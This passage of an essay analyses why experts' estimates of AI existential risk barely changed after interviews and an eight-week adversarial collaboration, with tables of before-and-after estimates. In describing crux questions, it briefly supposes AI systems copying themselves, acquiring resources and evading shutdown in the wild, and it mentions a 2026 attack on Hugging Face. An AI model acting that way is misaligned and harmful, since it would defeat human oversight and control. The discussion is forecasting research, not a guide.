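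Vael Gates presented the arguments to researchers more fully. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each, gave them some reasons to worry about AI, and discussed their objections. Gates had picked 92 of the 97 from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. ChatGPT was not yet public, so it can't have been the cause. Gates seems to have had more effect than Field's passages, perhaps because an interviewer can answer objections. But there was no control group, and people may have wanted to please someone who had taken an interest in their opinions. Their answers also don't show that the effect was large or that it made anyone more worried.

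Gates also found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written by other machine learning researchers, according to Field, who used 42 of the transcripts to find the most common objections. They may be deferring to insiders. They may also prefer this material because they can check technical claims but don't know how to check philosophical ones.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave far fewer people far more exposure to opposing views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It took place in April and May 2023. The eleven skeptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants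 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped recruit them.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The organisers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays on AI risk and let them question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views.

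Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 barely changed:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group changed its estimates more than the skeptics did, though largely because of the news. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI after GPT-4 came out. Only one cited anything like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

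The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control to AI would not count if a billion people survived under it. The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 1% among the skeptics and 32% in the other group. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and many in the group described themselves as concerned about advanced AI. Most of the skeptics were therefore not dismissing catastrophic risk, so we can learn little from their conduct about people who do.

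The skeptics could state the other side's case. One of them, under the alias Blake, wrote as an opponent would and complained that his own team was "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines". Concerned participants likewise reproduced the skeptics' main points, such as that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is very hard. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the summaries themselves, whereas a stricter test would mix real skeptics' statements with imitations and see whether readers could pick out the imitations. Some participants also felt that the other group had misunderstood them. Even so, these skeptics had far more exposure to the arguments than most of Field's respondents appear to have had.

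### What they still disagreed about

Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone. They also thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and they expected society to respond in time.

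The groups' estimates were much closer for a longer period. They gave median probabilities of 30% and 40% for a set of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they disliked theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

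Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. The best one asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. For example, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9% start 22.7 points apart. If METR found those abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Their combined forecast for that finding was about 22%, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. The best of some 250 suggested questions would therefore remove, on average, about a twentieth of the disagreement.

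The median skeptic said that such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. It seems, then, that evidence could lower the skeptics' confidence, though the median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly resembles such a finding, and the institute could learn a lot by asking the same eleven people whether their estimates have changed.

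Each group would change its estimates a good deal if its own peers changed theirs, which suggests that standing plays a part on both sides. The median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030. This can be sensible, because people whose judgement you trust have presumably changed their minds for a reason. But it can also let an opinion spread through a group without most members examining it.

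### Why hardly anybody moved

After the 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had not had time to absorb the arguments. That now looks like a poor explanation for these eleven skeptics, though it may still be true of the researchers who told Field they had never heard of instrumental convergence. If 80 hours of reading and debate moved the median skeptic by 0.02 points, we shouldn't expect much from explaining the arguments to everyone else. But the institute recruited people who had already been through the tournament and were still below 1%, so skeptics who were easier to persuade may not have been in the pool.

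Skeptics can't claim that the discussion vindicated them either. The final medians differ by a factor of more than 150, so at least one group is badly wrong, yet neither group changed its view much. Evidently, people who are badly wrong about AI risk can spend weeks with able opponents, learn to summarise the opposing case, and remain almost as sure as before. So when someone on either side reports that their view survived a long debate, we should give that very little weight.

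Small shifts in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed across various fields said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave complicated answers. Some of these scholars had run studies together that showed when each side's intuition held, which nobody can do for human extinction.

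Karger and colleagues think the similar stalemate in the 2022 tournament arose because participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. Strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This is a fair criticism of the believers, but a skeptic who forecasts 0.1% for 2100 is just as safe from being proved wrong soon as a believer who forecasts 25%.

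The team has since put this work through peer review. The Wharton page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, about one of the organisers, lists a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis* that covers two such studies.

Some of the tournament's short-range forecasts can also now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2025 that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, while domain experts had given 24.6%. The institute's 2026 results, described earlier, again showed experts guessing too low. Across all 38 questions with known answers, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Skeptics who gave slow progress as their reason for calm have now seen fast progress. If their confidence rests on standing, their estimates of the risk should stay the same. If the estimates haven't changed, the reason they gave probably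 never had much influence on those estimates.

### What a change of mind can show

Each side cites converts from the other. A conversion is useful evidence only if the person has changed their mind about the claim they used to make and gives a reason. Eric Schmidt's later warning about malicious use, for example, doesn't show that he no longer believes his 2016 remark about turning off the computers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their forecast dates both earlier and later, but they never stopped thinking AI was dangerous.

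There is also a limit to how often an open-minded skeptic should convert. The probability someone gives today should equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. So a person at 0.1% can have at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, and at most a 1% chance of reaching 10%, because otherwise the average would be above 0.1%. Someone at 25% could consistently expect much larger changes, such as a three-in-four chance of ending up near zero.

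So a skeptic who never budges may be open-minded, and a worried person who calms down hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake. Changes of mind can still reveal overconfidence in a group. Suppose an assessor followed a hundred people who had once put the risk at 0.1% and found forty of them at 1% or more. Only about ten should have risen that far, so the group had probably been too sure of itself. The evidence would be weaker if one dramatic event had moved all forty, because that would be a single surprise. The assessor would also have to choose the hundred people in advance, because newspapers interview people who change their minds and rarely those who don't.
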